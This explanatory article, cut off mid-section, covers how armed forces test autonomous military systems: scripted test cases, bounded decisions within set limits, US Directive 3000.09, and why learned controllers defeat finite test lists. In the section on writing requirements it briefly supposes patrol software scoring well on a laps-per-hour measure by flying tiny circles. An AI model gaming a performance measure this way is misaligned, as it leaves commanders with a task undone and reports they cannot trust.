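# Testing and evaluating autonomous military systems beyond scripted test cases

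## Military testing and the scripted test case

Testing collects evidence about how a system behaves, and evaluation judges that evidence against stated criteria. Armed forces test and evaluate the equipment they buy, partly to find faults while the design can still change and partly to learn whether the finished product is useful to the people who will have to fight with it. Autonomous systems are aircraft, vessels, ground vehicles and, more recently, software agents in headquarters that choose some of their own actions within limits people have set. They are difficult to test in the established way, which relies heavily on writing down the right response beforehand, because nobody can do that for every choice such a system may face.

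In a test, a drone might fly a set course while instruments on the ground record its track. An analyst then evaluates the drone by comparing that track with the error the buyer agreed to accept. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) treat the decision to field a system as separate from both testing and evaluation. The person who decides whether the drone goes to a squadron also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, and usually works outside the test organisation.

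The UK's Military Aviation Authority rewrote its rule on test and evaluation, *RA 2370*, in May 2026. *RA 2370* warns that the greatest risk to life may come from later use of the results and not from the trial alone. A wrong figure in the safety argument affects every aircraft in the fleet, so it can do more harm than a test crash that destroys one aircraft.

### Developmental and operational testing

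Developmental testing takes place during design and development to find faults and check that the system meets its specification, the written statement of what the builder has to deliver. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it works for its mission. A radio can pass developmental testing by transmitting at the specified power over the specified distance, then fail operational testing because a signaller in winter gloves cannot work the switches.

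In British military aviation, testers working under *RA 2370* check a system against two documents. For verification, they check it against the system requirements to see whether the builder built the system right. For validation, they go back to what the user originally asked for to see whether the builder built the right system.

In the United States, contractors and government testers share developmental testing, but only the government conducts operational testing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which plan and conduct the tests. At the Pentagon, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing and must approve the operational test plans of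 major programmes. For operational tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires a system representative of the production model, trained operators, realistic threats and surroundings, and scenarios drawn from sources such as the concept of operations, which describes how, where, by whom and for what the system will be used.

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Director's office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In November 2025 he ordered a further reduction in test oversight across the department. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

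In Britain, the defence technology company QinetiQ operates 16 land, sea and air ranges and test facilities for the Ministry of Defence, according to *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services*, the procurement agency DE&S's announcement of a five-year extension. *RA 2370* sets out five categories of aircraft trial. Developmental trials (Category 1) take an aircraft to its existing limits or past them. Operational trials (Category 5) cover tactics, weapon effectiveness and the use of mission systems, and normally stay inside those limits. A board of qualified people approves or rejects each trial on behalf of the person accountable for the risk to life, and only people with suitable qualifications and experience may design, supervise or conduct it.

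The scripted test case is the purest example of the conventional view of test and evaluation, which British officials want to move beyond. *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a Ministry of Defence reform plan last updated in January 2026, describes that view as "a segregated assurance activity to check a standard has been met".

### Anatomy of a scripted test case

A scripted test case fixes the starting conditions, the events and the expected response in advance. For example, a test might check whether an autopilot holds a small aircraft at a set altitude after a gust. This example is hypothetical, but its parts are typical.

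- Requirement: with altitude hold on, the aircraft shall stay within 100 feet of the set altitude during a vertical gust of 20 feet per second, and shall be back within 20 feet of it after 15 seconds.
- Starting conditions: level flight at 5,000 feet and 120 knots in still air, half the fuel gone, altitude hold on.
- Stimulus: an upward gust of 20 feet per second, lasting two seconds.
- Expected response: the aircraft rises, the autopilot lowers the nose, and the aircraft settles back at 5,000 feet.
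- Pass criterion: the two limits in the requirement, as applied to the recorded altitude.

If h(t) is the altitude in feet t seconds after the gust begins, the error is e(t) = h(t) − 5,000. The aircraft passes if |e(t)| ≤ 100 throughout the run and |e(t)| ≤ 20 from t = 15 onwards, so two analysts working separately would score a run the same way. On a first run, the aircraft might climb 70 feet too high, return to within 20 feet of the target after 11 seconds and stay there, which would be a pass. On a second run, with a heavier load, it might again peak at 70 feet too high but then swing up and down, and still be 25 feet off at 18 seconds. It would fail, and the engineer would learn that the autopilot is damping the motion too weakly.

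(Nobody can order a gust from the weather, of course. The tester runs the case in a simulator, or knocks the real aircraft off its altitude with a sharp control input and records the recovery.)

The requirement comes from what the aircraft has to do. For example, it may have to fly steadily because it carries a camera and the pictures would otherwise blur. American programmes record such links in a master plan for testing. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, that plan includes the objectives and thresholds from the document that defines the capability the programme must deliver. People can therefore trace a failed case to a specific approved requirement and debate whether to fix the autopilot or relax the requirement.

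Test teams try a sample of gusts on an autopilot, not every possible one. They might test three weights, three speeds and two gust directions, which makes 18 cases. If the aircraft passes all 18, an engineer who knows how the autopilot works will usually trust it at the weights and speeds in between. Established methods require behaviour orderly enough for a sample to represent the whole range, as it is with this kind of autopilot. They have never required testers to list every behaviour in advance, as Richard and colleagues point out.

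### Where the judgement used to sit

The arrangement worked for crewed systems because the script had to cover only the machine. If the gust comes off a ridge while cloud is building and fuel is running low, the autopilot goes on holding 5,000 feet, and the pilot decides whether to climb, turn back or press on. The test card doesn't cover that decision. The air force trains and assesses pilots for such decisions separately, through years of training and qualifications earned in stages. Moving the pilot to a ground station changes little. A remotely operated drone still has a qualified person at the controls, so testers still need only check whether it does what that person commands.

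Two bodies of evidence therefore supported each flight, one about the machine and one about the operator. With an autonomous system, nobody is in continuous control. The test article, the testers' term for whatever is being evaluated, now makes judgements that the operator used to make, so the operator's training record is no longer evidence of their quality.

Much of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the consequences of that move. It describes a large shift of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and the loss of an independent layer of protection. It also notes that a concept of operations traditionally leaves out many assumptions because human readers can supply them correctly. When the reader is software, somebody has to find those assumptions and write them down. The old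 arrangement was not completely safe either. The guidebook acknowledges that accidents kill several people and cost the department millions of dollars in equipment every year, even with highly trained operators.

In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 QinetiQ paper, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs expected the boundary between technical and operational assurance to blur, because operators build trust in such a system throughout development, integration, training and deployment.

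The guidebook comes from the Pentagon office for developmental test, evaluation and assessments, which works under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office held its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and sponsored two more, in 2019 and 2022. It originally planned to publish the guidebook in 2024, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems*, the office's web page under the department's new name. The guidebook appeared in September 2025. It is mainly for independent government testers in the developmental phase, and it is guidance that programmes are free to ignore. Operational testers have a separate manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, one of five that accompany the 2024 instruction, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Director's office. Parts of the guidebook depend on future work. For example,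 it recommends measuring autonomous systems against the standards that human operators have to meet, but the tools for doing so were still in development when it was written. The guidebook is good evidence of what experienced American testers recommend, but it gives less support for the claim that their recommendations work.

### Autonomy, automation and artificial intelligence

The Department of Defense guidebook's glossary defines autonomy as the ability to "achieve goals while operating independently of external control". The system must be able to direct itself towards the goal and do so without outside help.

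An automatic system gives a fixed response to a condition that its designers foresaw, as a thermostat or the autopilot above does. The guidebook leaves out "automatic systems without complex rules", but complexity comes in degrees, so some cases will be borderline. A rough test is whether a competent person, given the inputs, could write down the one correct output before the run, as they easily could for the autopilot.

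Autonomy is different from artificial intelligence (AI), which is a machine's capacity for work that would usually take a human mind, such as recognising objects or drawing conclusions. People confuse the two because they often appear together. Autonomy describes what people have delegated to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out the delegated task. A program that picks out tanks in photographs for an analyst uses AI but has little or no autonomy. A vehicle can also be autonomous without using machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

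The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle. A learned component might interpret the camera images, a planner with hand-written rules might choose the route, and a third component might combine their outputs into steering and braking. Testers can examine each component alone, much as they test an aircraft's flight controls before installing them, but they still have to test the whole vehicle afterwards. The natural measure then changes from how many pedestrians the camera software detects to whether the vehicle delivers its cargo safely.

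The guidebook covers only systems that act physically in the world, so it excludes aids to human decision-making. It also largely excludes the AI agents that Richard and colleagues examine. These agents work in command and control, the directing of military forces, where they choose which sources to consult, operate software tools and hand tasks to other agents. Here too, the system under test makes some of the judgements that a trained person used to make.

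### Observe, orient, decide, act

The guidebook describes what goes on inside an autonomous system using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of human decision-making borrowed from military thought. Its example is an undersea vehicle, which might be surveying the seabed outside a harbour.

The vehicle observes through sonar, navigation sensors and communications receivers, and software filters the raw signals into digital measurements. Errors can arise at this stage if a sensor is noisy or out of calibration, or if the vehicle's acoustic communications interfere with its sonar.

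In the orienting step, the software works out what the measurements mean by comparing them with its settings, the mission plan and a stored model of the world. It interprets an echo as an object, and if the object was missing from last month's survey, it treats it as a possible mine. The stored model limits how the software can interpret an echo. If the model contains no lobster pots, the software will classify a lobster pot as something else.

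At the deciding stage, the software ranks goals, divides battery power, time and computing capacity among them, and chooses a course of action. The vehicle might circle back for a closer look, log the position and carry on, or surface and report. It then acts by turning, dropping a marker or transmitting. Its new position changes what the sonar picks up next, and the loop begins again.

Observing and acting involve the water, but orienting and deciding happen entirely in the computer, so testers can simulate the sea and run these two middle stages through many environments quickly. However, because the stages feed one another, a delay or small calibration error in one can grow as it passes through the rest. A vehicle may therefore fail even though every component passed its own test.

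The autopilot also runs a loop, but a simple one. It reads the altimeter, compares the reading with the target altitude, and moves the elevator. It has no model for interpreting the reading and no alternative actions to choose from. A tester could easily fill in most of the same form for the undersea vehicle. The starting conditions are a position, a depth and a state of charge, and the stimulus is a dummy mine on the seabed. The expected response is harder to fill in, because the best action depends on the battery, the tide, the confidence of the classification and the mission plan's priorities, and two competent naval officers could well write different answers.

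## Decisions made freely within fixed limits

A bounded decision is a choice that a system makes for itself within limits people have set in advance. People can write these limits even when they can't specify the right choice. Two naval officers might disagree about what an undersea vehicle should do next but agree that it must not surface in the shipping lane or run its battery too low to get home.

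In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, the US Air Force test pilot Greg Search (2026) describes a very simple example. Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to work with crewed fighters. The first time the autonomy software controlled one of these aircraft in live flight, it had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area on a map, and work out which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search commanded a pre-planned heading. Search does not say whether the turn would have taken the jet out of the area. If it would have, the software was about to break a limit; otherwise, it had made a choice that the written task allowed but the team didn't want, since an unexpected turn could cause a mid-air collision.

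### A definition

Let s stand for the situation: the system's position, its fuel and equipment, its surroundings and the orders in force. People fix a rule that gives, for every situation, a set P(s) of permitted actions. The system has a criterion U that scores actions, perhaps by how much sea they let it watch per hour. It then takes

a* = argmax U(a, s), over all a in P(s),

which means the permitted action with the highest score. (Real planning software often settles for a good action instead of hunting for the very best, which makes no difference here.) The decision is bounded if people fixed the rule P beforehand, P(s) contains at least two actions that differ in some way that matters, and nobody fixed which of them the system would take.

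An engineer may have written the criterion, or machine learning may have produced it. It is the system's own only in that the system applies it to the case at hand.

The actions a fixed rule permits can change during a flight. Suppose an aircraft must land with 30 minutes of fuel left. Just after take-off, the rule may allow a 50-mile detour, but three hours later it excludes one. Sometimes the rule leaves only one action, and the system is then effectively following a script. A single flight can therefore include both free choice and scripted behaviour. According to Search, a conventional aircraft that loses contact with its pilot follows a fixed set of pre-approved actions. Designers could give an aircraft plenty of choice on patrol and still have it follow such a set if the radio link fails.

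### Scripts, chance, learning and growing options

A bounded decision can be as predictable as a scripted response. A route planner that always returns the same route for the same inputs is, in principle, as predictable as the autopilot in the gust test. But nobody specified its route beforehand, and its designers have to run it to find out which route it will return.

A bounded decision also differs from random variation. Two flights on the same task rarely produce the same track, because wind, sensor noise and timing alter the inputs, and a small difference can tip the choice between two routes with nearly equal scores. Search makes the same point about trained models, whose behaviour can look random but follows from the data they receive, so testers can measure its tendencies. Testers can also replay the recorded inputs to see whether the system makes the same choice. Some planners use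 random numbers to generate candidate routes and will vary even on replay, but they still score the candidates. A system that picked between two permitted routes purely at random would stay within its limits, but it would not be making a decision in the sense used here.

A system that learns during use changes U. In a given situation, it might prefer the northern route on Monday and the southern one by Friday, even though its limits have not changed. Monday's test is then only weak evidence about Friday's behaviour. Adding a new radio mast to the system's map does not count as learning here, because it changes s but not U. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that weapons which learn in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing needed before they could permissibly be fielded. The paper therefore leaves such learning out of its basic definition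 of autonomy, since including it would settle the debate about these weapons by definition. Separating learning from autonomy also helps testers, who can then examine a system's freedom to choose without also having to deal with a changing U.

An agent can acquire new actions while running. A software agent in a headquarters, for instance, might write a small program that lets it do something nobody had listed. Whether the new action is permitted depends on how people wrote the limits. If they listed what the agent may do, the action is forbidden until someone adds it. If they listed only what it may not do, the action is permitted by default, and P(s) grows without anyone deciding that it should. A patrol aircraft is easier to limit because its controls give it the same basic movements throughout a flight.

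### Kinds of limit

Limits on autonomous systems fall roughly into four kinds.

- **Physical envelope:** the speeds, heights, loads and energy reserves within which the vehicle can operate safely. Engineers usually set these from the design and from earlier tests.
- **Area and time:** where the system may go and for how long. A commander or an airspace controller sets these, and may change them during the mission.
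- **Actions and targets:** what the system may do, and to what. An aircraft might have permission to photograph a boat but not to jam its radio.
- **Authority:** which actions the system may take without a person agreeing first.

An action has to satisfy all of them at once, so P(s) is the overlap of the sets that the separate limits leave.

Authority differs from the other limits because it makes an action depend on a person's answer. That requires a working link and someone with time to reply. Search describes a fighter pilot who, while flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy, may manage only one input to an accompanying aircraft every five minutes. If that aircraft were flying at 300 knots and needed approval before each turn, it could cover 25 nautical miles while waiting. It makes more sense to reserve human authority for a few consequential actions. Search predicts that agents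 could one day control these aircraft from engine start to return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already sets limits of these kinds for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints, consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

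The directive doesn't specify distances or times, so somebody has to set them for each use. Suppose a commander limits a munition that circles in search of targets to an area five miles square and 20 minutes. If it is still closing on a target when the time runs out, it must break off or request permission to continue, and if the enemy is jamming the link, it can only break off.

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) traces how this wording changed. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, which required only a limit on time. The 2023 version added the geographic area and the other constraints. Scharre takes the paragraph to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The same revision replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

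Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. With every weapon the directive covers, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The human choice may therefore come entirely before launch, in which case the weapon's limits must keep its actions consistent with that judgement for the rest of the engagement.

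A weapon could stay within all its limits by never firing. The directive's glossary rules this out by defining the aim as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives".

This 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to raise concerns about a rapid update. His letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), credits the existing policy with keeping these weapons geographically limited and open to termination. In late July, Tan (2026) argued for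 updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. In a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood still give the 2023 definition as the American one, which suggests but doesn't prove that no public replacement had appeared.

### A patrol with one corner closed

The directive's limits apply to engagements, and it excludes unarmed platforms. Most of an autonomous aircraft's decisions, such as where to fly next, need limits from another source. Search gives the example of an aircraft on a routine combat patrol that has to stay within a geographic area. If one corner of the area becomes unavailable, a human would find the change minor, but an agent suddenly has many more options and may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of flying along the boundary.

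In an invented example, an unarmed aircraft with a search radar flies at 120 knots, or two nautical miles a minute. Its orders are to patrol from 10:00 to 14:00 and report any boats in an area 40 miles from west to east and 30 from north to south. It must stay inside the area, fly between 10,000 and 15,000 feet, and land with at least 30 minutes of fuel left. For the first hour it flies clockwise laps of the boundary, each 140 miles long. At 11:00 the operator closes a 10-mile square in the north-east corner.

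Several routes respect the limits:

- Follow the new edge, along the west and south sides of the closed square. The lap is still 140 miles, because the two new sides are as long as the two they replace.
- Cut the corner. The aircraft leaves the north edge 12 miles before the closed square and flies diagonally to a point on the east edge 12 miles south of it. The diagonal passes about 1.4 miles from the square, and the lap shrinks to about 127 miles, or 64 minutes instead of 70.
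- Give up laps and fly up and down the open area in parallel lanes.
- Go home at once, which breaks no limit but abandons the task.

Others break them:

- Carry on with the old lap, through the closed square.
- Cut the corner too late, on a diagonal that starts where the closed square begins and runs straight across it.
- Go round the outside of the closed square, and so leave the patrol area.
- Stay out so long that less than 30 minutes of fuel remains at landing.

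On some routes the order is silent:

- Skim along the edge of the closed square at a distance of 100 yards.
- Fly close by the closed square to point the radar into it.
- Circle over a harbour in the south-west for an hour while the rest of the area goes unwatched.

The best permitted route depends on how far the radar reaches that day, which is a good reason to leave the decision to the aircraft. If the radar reaches 20 miles, either lap covers the whole open area, and cutting the corner lets the aircraft check it more often. If rough seas reduce the reach to five miles, both laps leave the middle unwatched and the lanes are better.

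Autonomous aircraft need a default rule for situations their orders don't cover. If the rule permits anything the order doesn't forbid, the aircraft may fly right along the edge of a closed square, and a tester can call that unwise but not a breach. A rule that forbids anything the order doesn't authorise requires the aircraft to ask first, so an operator has to be free to answer. Human crews manage without a default because they can usually guess why a square was closed and how much room to leave.

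Search suggests that an agent trained for one mission in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an area of another shape. Closing the corner turns this rectangle into an L, so a change that looks trivial on the map could take the software outside the conditions it trained for. Search gives no figures for this, so the claim is best treated as an experienced tester's warning about where to look for problems.

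### Writing requirements that leave something to decide

The patrol order did not cover some points because limits are hard to write. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems illustrates the problem with a robot arm that has to grasp a tool and avoid objects. The tool is an object, so an arm that followed the instructions literally would never pick it up.

An engineer could fix this by adding detail, such as a requirement that the arm approach from directly above, at 10 centimetres a second, with its fingers 8 centimetres apart. A tester can check every part of that, but the engineer has now made all the decisions. If the tool has rolled under a shelf, an arm that meets the requirement will hit the shelf. The opposite mistake is to require only that the arm pick up the tool "safely". This allows any method, but two testers could watch the same run and disagree about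 whether it passed, for example if the arm brushed against a loose cable. The guidebook lists requirements that are "too broad or too narrow" among the main difficulties of testing autonomy.

Its remedy is to state which decisions the system must make, what knowledge they require and how testers will measure a decision's fitness, meaning how well it serves the task. For the arm and the patrol aircraft, the result might look like this:

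| | Robot arm | Patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Which grip and path to use; whether to move an obstacle, go round it or wait | Which route to fly after a closure; how to divide time between parts of the area |
| Knowledge | Where the tool is; which nearby things are fragile, and which are people | The closed area's edges; fuel; the radar's reach; when the aircraft last saw each part |
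| Fitness | Share of attempts that end with the tool in hand within 10 seconds; closest approach to each kind of object | Longest time that any open part goes unseen; fuel left at landing |

The entries contain no instructions to turn left or approach from above, but a tester could still score a run against them. The work now lies in choosing the measure, which can also go wrong. If fitness for the aircraft were the number of laps per hour, the software could score well by flying tiny circles in the south-west corner.

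### Limits that conflict

The definition assumes that P(s) contains at least one action. Suppose the operator closes the corner while the aircraft is inside it, two miles from both the north and the east edge of the patrol area. Flying east would take the aircraft out of the closed airspace in one minute, but also out of its patrol area. Flying west would keep it in the patrol area, but it would spend four minutes in closed airspace. Every available action breaks at least one limit, so the permitted set is empty and the formula has no answer.

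The directive's solution for weapons, to terminate the attack or ask an operator, fits this case badly. Breaking off an attack is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and it may fly several miles before an operator reads the question and replies.

Crews of conventional aircraft use another method, which Search mentions in passing. They honour limits in order of priority. If artillery is firing through the corner, the closure should outrank the patrol boundary and the aircraft should leave to the east. If the eastern edge is the border of a neutral country, it should probably fly west. Once people have ranked the limits, the set of permitted actions is no longer empty, because the system can choose among actions that break only the lowest-ranking limit, as briefly as possible. Without a ranking, the aircraft would be deciding which of its commanders' limits mattered most, so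 its decision would no longer be bounded.

### Limits the system cannot sense

A system works from an estimate of the true situation s, built from sensors and messages, and chooses from the actions that would be permitted if that estimate were right. Jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications, all on the directive's list of possible causes of failure, can each make the estimate wrong. An aircraft with a false satellite position can fly through the closed corner while satisfying every limit in its own calculations.

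For limits on position, designers can allow for error by permitting only actions that would be acceptable at every position consistent with the readings. If the aircraft's position could be wrong by up to one mile, the diagonal that passes 1.4 miles from the closed square is still acceptable. If it could be wrong by two miles, the aircraft must choose a diagonal further away. Larger errors rule out more routes, and if none are left, the aircraft needs a fallback that people chose before the flight.

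A margin in miles doesn't help with a limit that no sensor can measure. For example, an aircraft ordered to keep away from civilian boats can't tell from radar who is aboard. People can replace the limit with something measurable, such as staying two miles from every boat, or they can limit the aircraft's authority and have it ask for permission. The measurable version is only a substitute, and it may make the aircraft useless for identifying boats. A separate monitor that enforces limits in flight has the same weakness, since it can act only on what it can measure. The directive's phrase about the intentions of commanders and operators raises the same problem for weapons. No sensor can detect an intention, so someone has to translate it into coordinates and minutes, and a weapon that stays within those numbers may still do something the commander never meant.

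A lost message can have the same effect. If the closure order never arrives, the aircraft will continue its old lap into the closed corner. Its choice is reasonable given the information it has, but the danger to it and to others is just as great. A tester therefore needs two records, one of where the aircraft was and one of the information it was using when it chose.

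## Why a list of scripted cases stops being enough

A test team could write scripted cases for the patrol aircraft, just as for the autopilot. One case might close the north-east corner at 11:00 in clear weather, another might close it in fog with a weak radio link, and each would name the route the aircraft should fly next. Even if the aircraft passed 500 of these cases, the team would have little reason to believe that it decides well on patrol. The argument for this has four premises:

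1. A finite list of cases supports a claim about other conditions only if testers can infer what happens between the cases.
2. The possible conditions are too many to test, and learned behaviour can change abruptly between two that look alike.
3. A script needs one expected response, but many situations allow several good ones.
4. A script fixes what happens next, so the system's choices have no consequences and nobody sees whether it can cope with them.

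### Inferring what happens between the cases

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), by Porter, McAnally and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres in the US, says testers can either test every situation a system may face or test some and generalise to the rest. Generalising requires a model of what makes the outcome change. For aircraft, that model is aerodynamics. Testers fly an aircraft near the edges of its expected safe range and infer that it is safe in between. The 18 gust cases were enough for the autopilot for the same reason.

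Engineers can predict how a simple landmine will behave in a field where nobody has tested it, because they know that pressure alone sets it off. They also know that it can't tell a soldier from a farmer. A sentry robot that shoots any enemy who comes too close does much the same job, but nobody can make these predictions about it without knowing how it recognises an enemy.

With learned software, testers often don't know which features of a scene the system responds to. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that learned to drive on roads where the ground rises at the edge, usually at a kerb. If it learned to look for the rise, it would pass every test on such roads but drive off the edge of a mountain road, where the ground falls away. A thousand more tests on streets with kerbs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the ground would rise at the edge in all of them. Porter and colleagues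 add that good behaviour nobody predicted should lower testers' confidence as much as bad behaviour, since both show that their model of the system is wrong.

### Thirty billion combinations

Most autonomous systems can encounter too many situations to test them all. Suppose the team describes each situation on patrol by 15 factors: wind, visibility, cloud base, icing, sea state, time of day, fuel, the number of boats, their speed, other aircraft nearby, radio link quality, satellite position error, the size of the closed area, its location, and how much warning the operator gives. If each factor has five levels, there are 5¹⁵ combinations, or about 30.5 billion. A computer that simulated one case every millisecond would need 353 days to run them all.

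Realistic simulations are much slower than that. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), which describes an entry in a drone-testing software competition, reports that a single simulated flight takes several minutes. At three minutes per flight, the full set would take one computer about 174,000 years, or 10,000 computers about 17 years.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios at "billions to trillions". It gives no calculation, but adding three more factors to the patrol example would produce 3.8 trillion combinations, and the guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone. It also points out that the same elements at different distances, or with different timing, are in effect a new case.

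But a large number of combinations is a problem only if the system's response might not change smoothly from one to the next. An engineer could divide the autopilot's conditions just as finely and also get billions of cases, but most would be redundant because the aircraft's response changes smoothly between them.

### Abrupt changes between similar conditions

Some of the best recent evidence comes from civilian driving research. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path, could make an ordinary turn at a junction. The tests used simulators that rebuild real streets from recorded drives and let the model drive. In one simulator, the models attempted each of 99 turns from eight slightly different starts. Most starts were 25 metres before the junction, and some of those shifted the car half a metre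 sideways, rotated it by 3°, or changed its speed by one metre per second.

For most of the models, between 23% and 41% of the turns had mixed results, meaning that the same model passed from some starts and failed from others. For one model the figure was 69%. Failures were hard to predict from the approach to the junction. Ten metres before it, about four in five starts had headings within 2° of those of the successful starts on the same turn, yet two in five of these went on to fail.

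Gao and colleagues then took turns that three of the models normally passed and rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. The models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 of these turns. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. A tester who knew about the 4° problem could add it to the list of cases. But two of the models failed when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn and the third when it pointed towards the outside, so what testers learn about one model may not apply to the next, whereas aerodynamics is the same for every aircraft.

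A second experiment shows why changing one factor at a time can mislead. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested software that performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives away forwards. The software's developers had reported a 90.11% success rate on dry asphalt from a single starting state. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials, covering every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reversing speeds, three headings at which the car begins to straighten out, day or night, and three lengths of run after the manoeuvre. The car turned round and settled properly in 195 trials, or 16.9%.

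That drop exaggerates the effect of changed conditions, because most trials in the grid replaced the learned reversing speed and heading with other values. The differences between settings are more informative. Straightening out later helped at 10 metres per second but ruined the manoeuvre at 6. A team that tested only one pair of settings could have reported a success rate anywhere from 0% to 56.2%. The waiting time also mattered. When the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, every trial failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. With a wait of 2.5 seconds or more, between 17% and 27% succeeded.

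Robot arms have shown the same weakness. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on several of the same kinds of change. Their success rates averaged 58% when the camera changed and 60% when the robot changed. The best model averaged 85% across all the changes, so the problem seems to be shrinking but hasn't gone away.

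Learned control can also generalise well. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) compares three flight control systems for an interceptor in simulation. The learned system performed as well as before against a weaving target of a type not used in its training, while the other two did significantly worse. Testers therefore have to rule out abrupt changes for each system. A list of passed cases can't do this, because a change may lie between two of the cases. Statistical designs can reduce the number of runs, but they also depend on inference between sampled points.

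### The comparison with human operators

Air forces let pilots fly without testing them in 30 billion situations, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

Examiners can generalise from a few test flights because they already have a good model of how people think. Porter and colleagues describe common sense as the set of mental models that we assume other people use. If a pilot can land on a grey runway, the examiner doesn't need to check that the pilot also recognises a wet one. Testers can't make the same assumption about software. Another IDA study, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), concludes that testers will have to check explicitly for failures that human training and common sense used to prevent.

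Sparrow and colleagues also point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force. Suppose 100 pilots each have an independent 1% chance of being fooled by a decoy. On average, one pilot is fooled, and the chance that ten or more are fooled is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 aircraft run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the decoy fools that software. The average is still one aircraft, but the decoy fools either none of them or all 100. An enemy who discovers the flaw could use it against the whole fleet at once.

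The difference is smaller in practice. Pilots who went through the same school share some bad habits, and two aircraft with the same software may see the decoy from different angles and respond differently. Identical software also has advantages, since a test of one aircraft is evidence about all the others, and one correction can fix the whole fleet. But an air force may reasonably want a lower error rate from software it copies into every aircraft than it would accept from its pilots.

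### Repeatability and coverage

Another objection is that much of this software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. If the aircraft passes a case today, it will pass the identical case tomorrow, which no one can guarantee of a pilot.

Repeatability is useful, but only for cases the team has already run. If a program turns situation s into action f(s), running s a thousand times gives f(s) a thousand times and doesn't show what the program would do in a different situation, s′. Repeating a case therefore adds nothing to coverage, the share of possible conditions that the team has tested. In the driving experiment, Gao and colleagues reproduced the stored result exactly when they reran a drive unchanged, but a rotation of 4° could still turn a pass into a failure.

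Software engineers use the similar term "code coverage" for the share of a program's lines that run during a test. The Department of Defense guidebook warns against confusing the two. Tests could run every line of the patrol aircraft's software without including fog.

Some systems don't even behave the same way each time they run the same case. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports that language models commanding drones varied in behaviour from run to run. The experimenters fixed faults in their own software and reran some failed trials, but didn't repeat any of the passes. They treated the pass rates as upper estimates, because retrying only the failures would have raised the rates even without a fix. When a system varies like this, passing a scripted case once isn't reliable evidence that it will pass the same case again.

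### Situations with several good answers

Scripts also cause problems in the cases the team does run, because somebody has to specify the expected response to each one.

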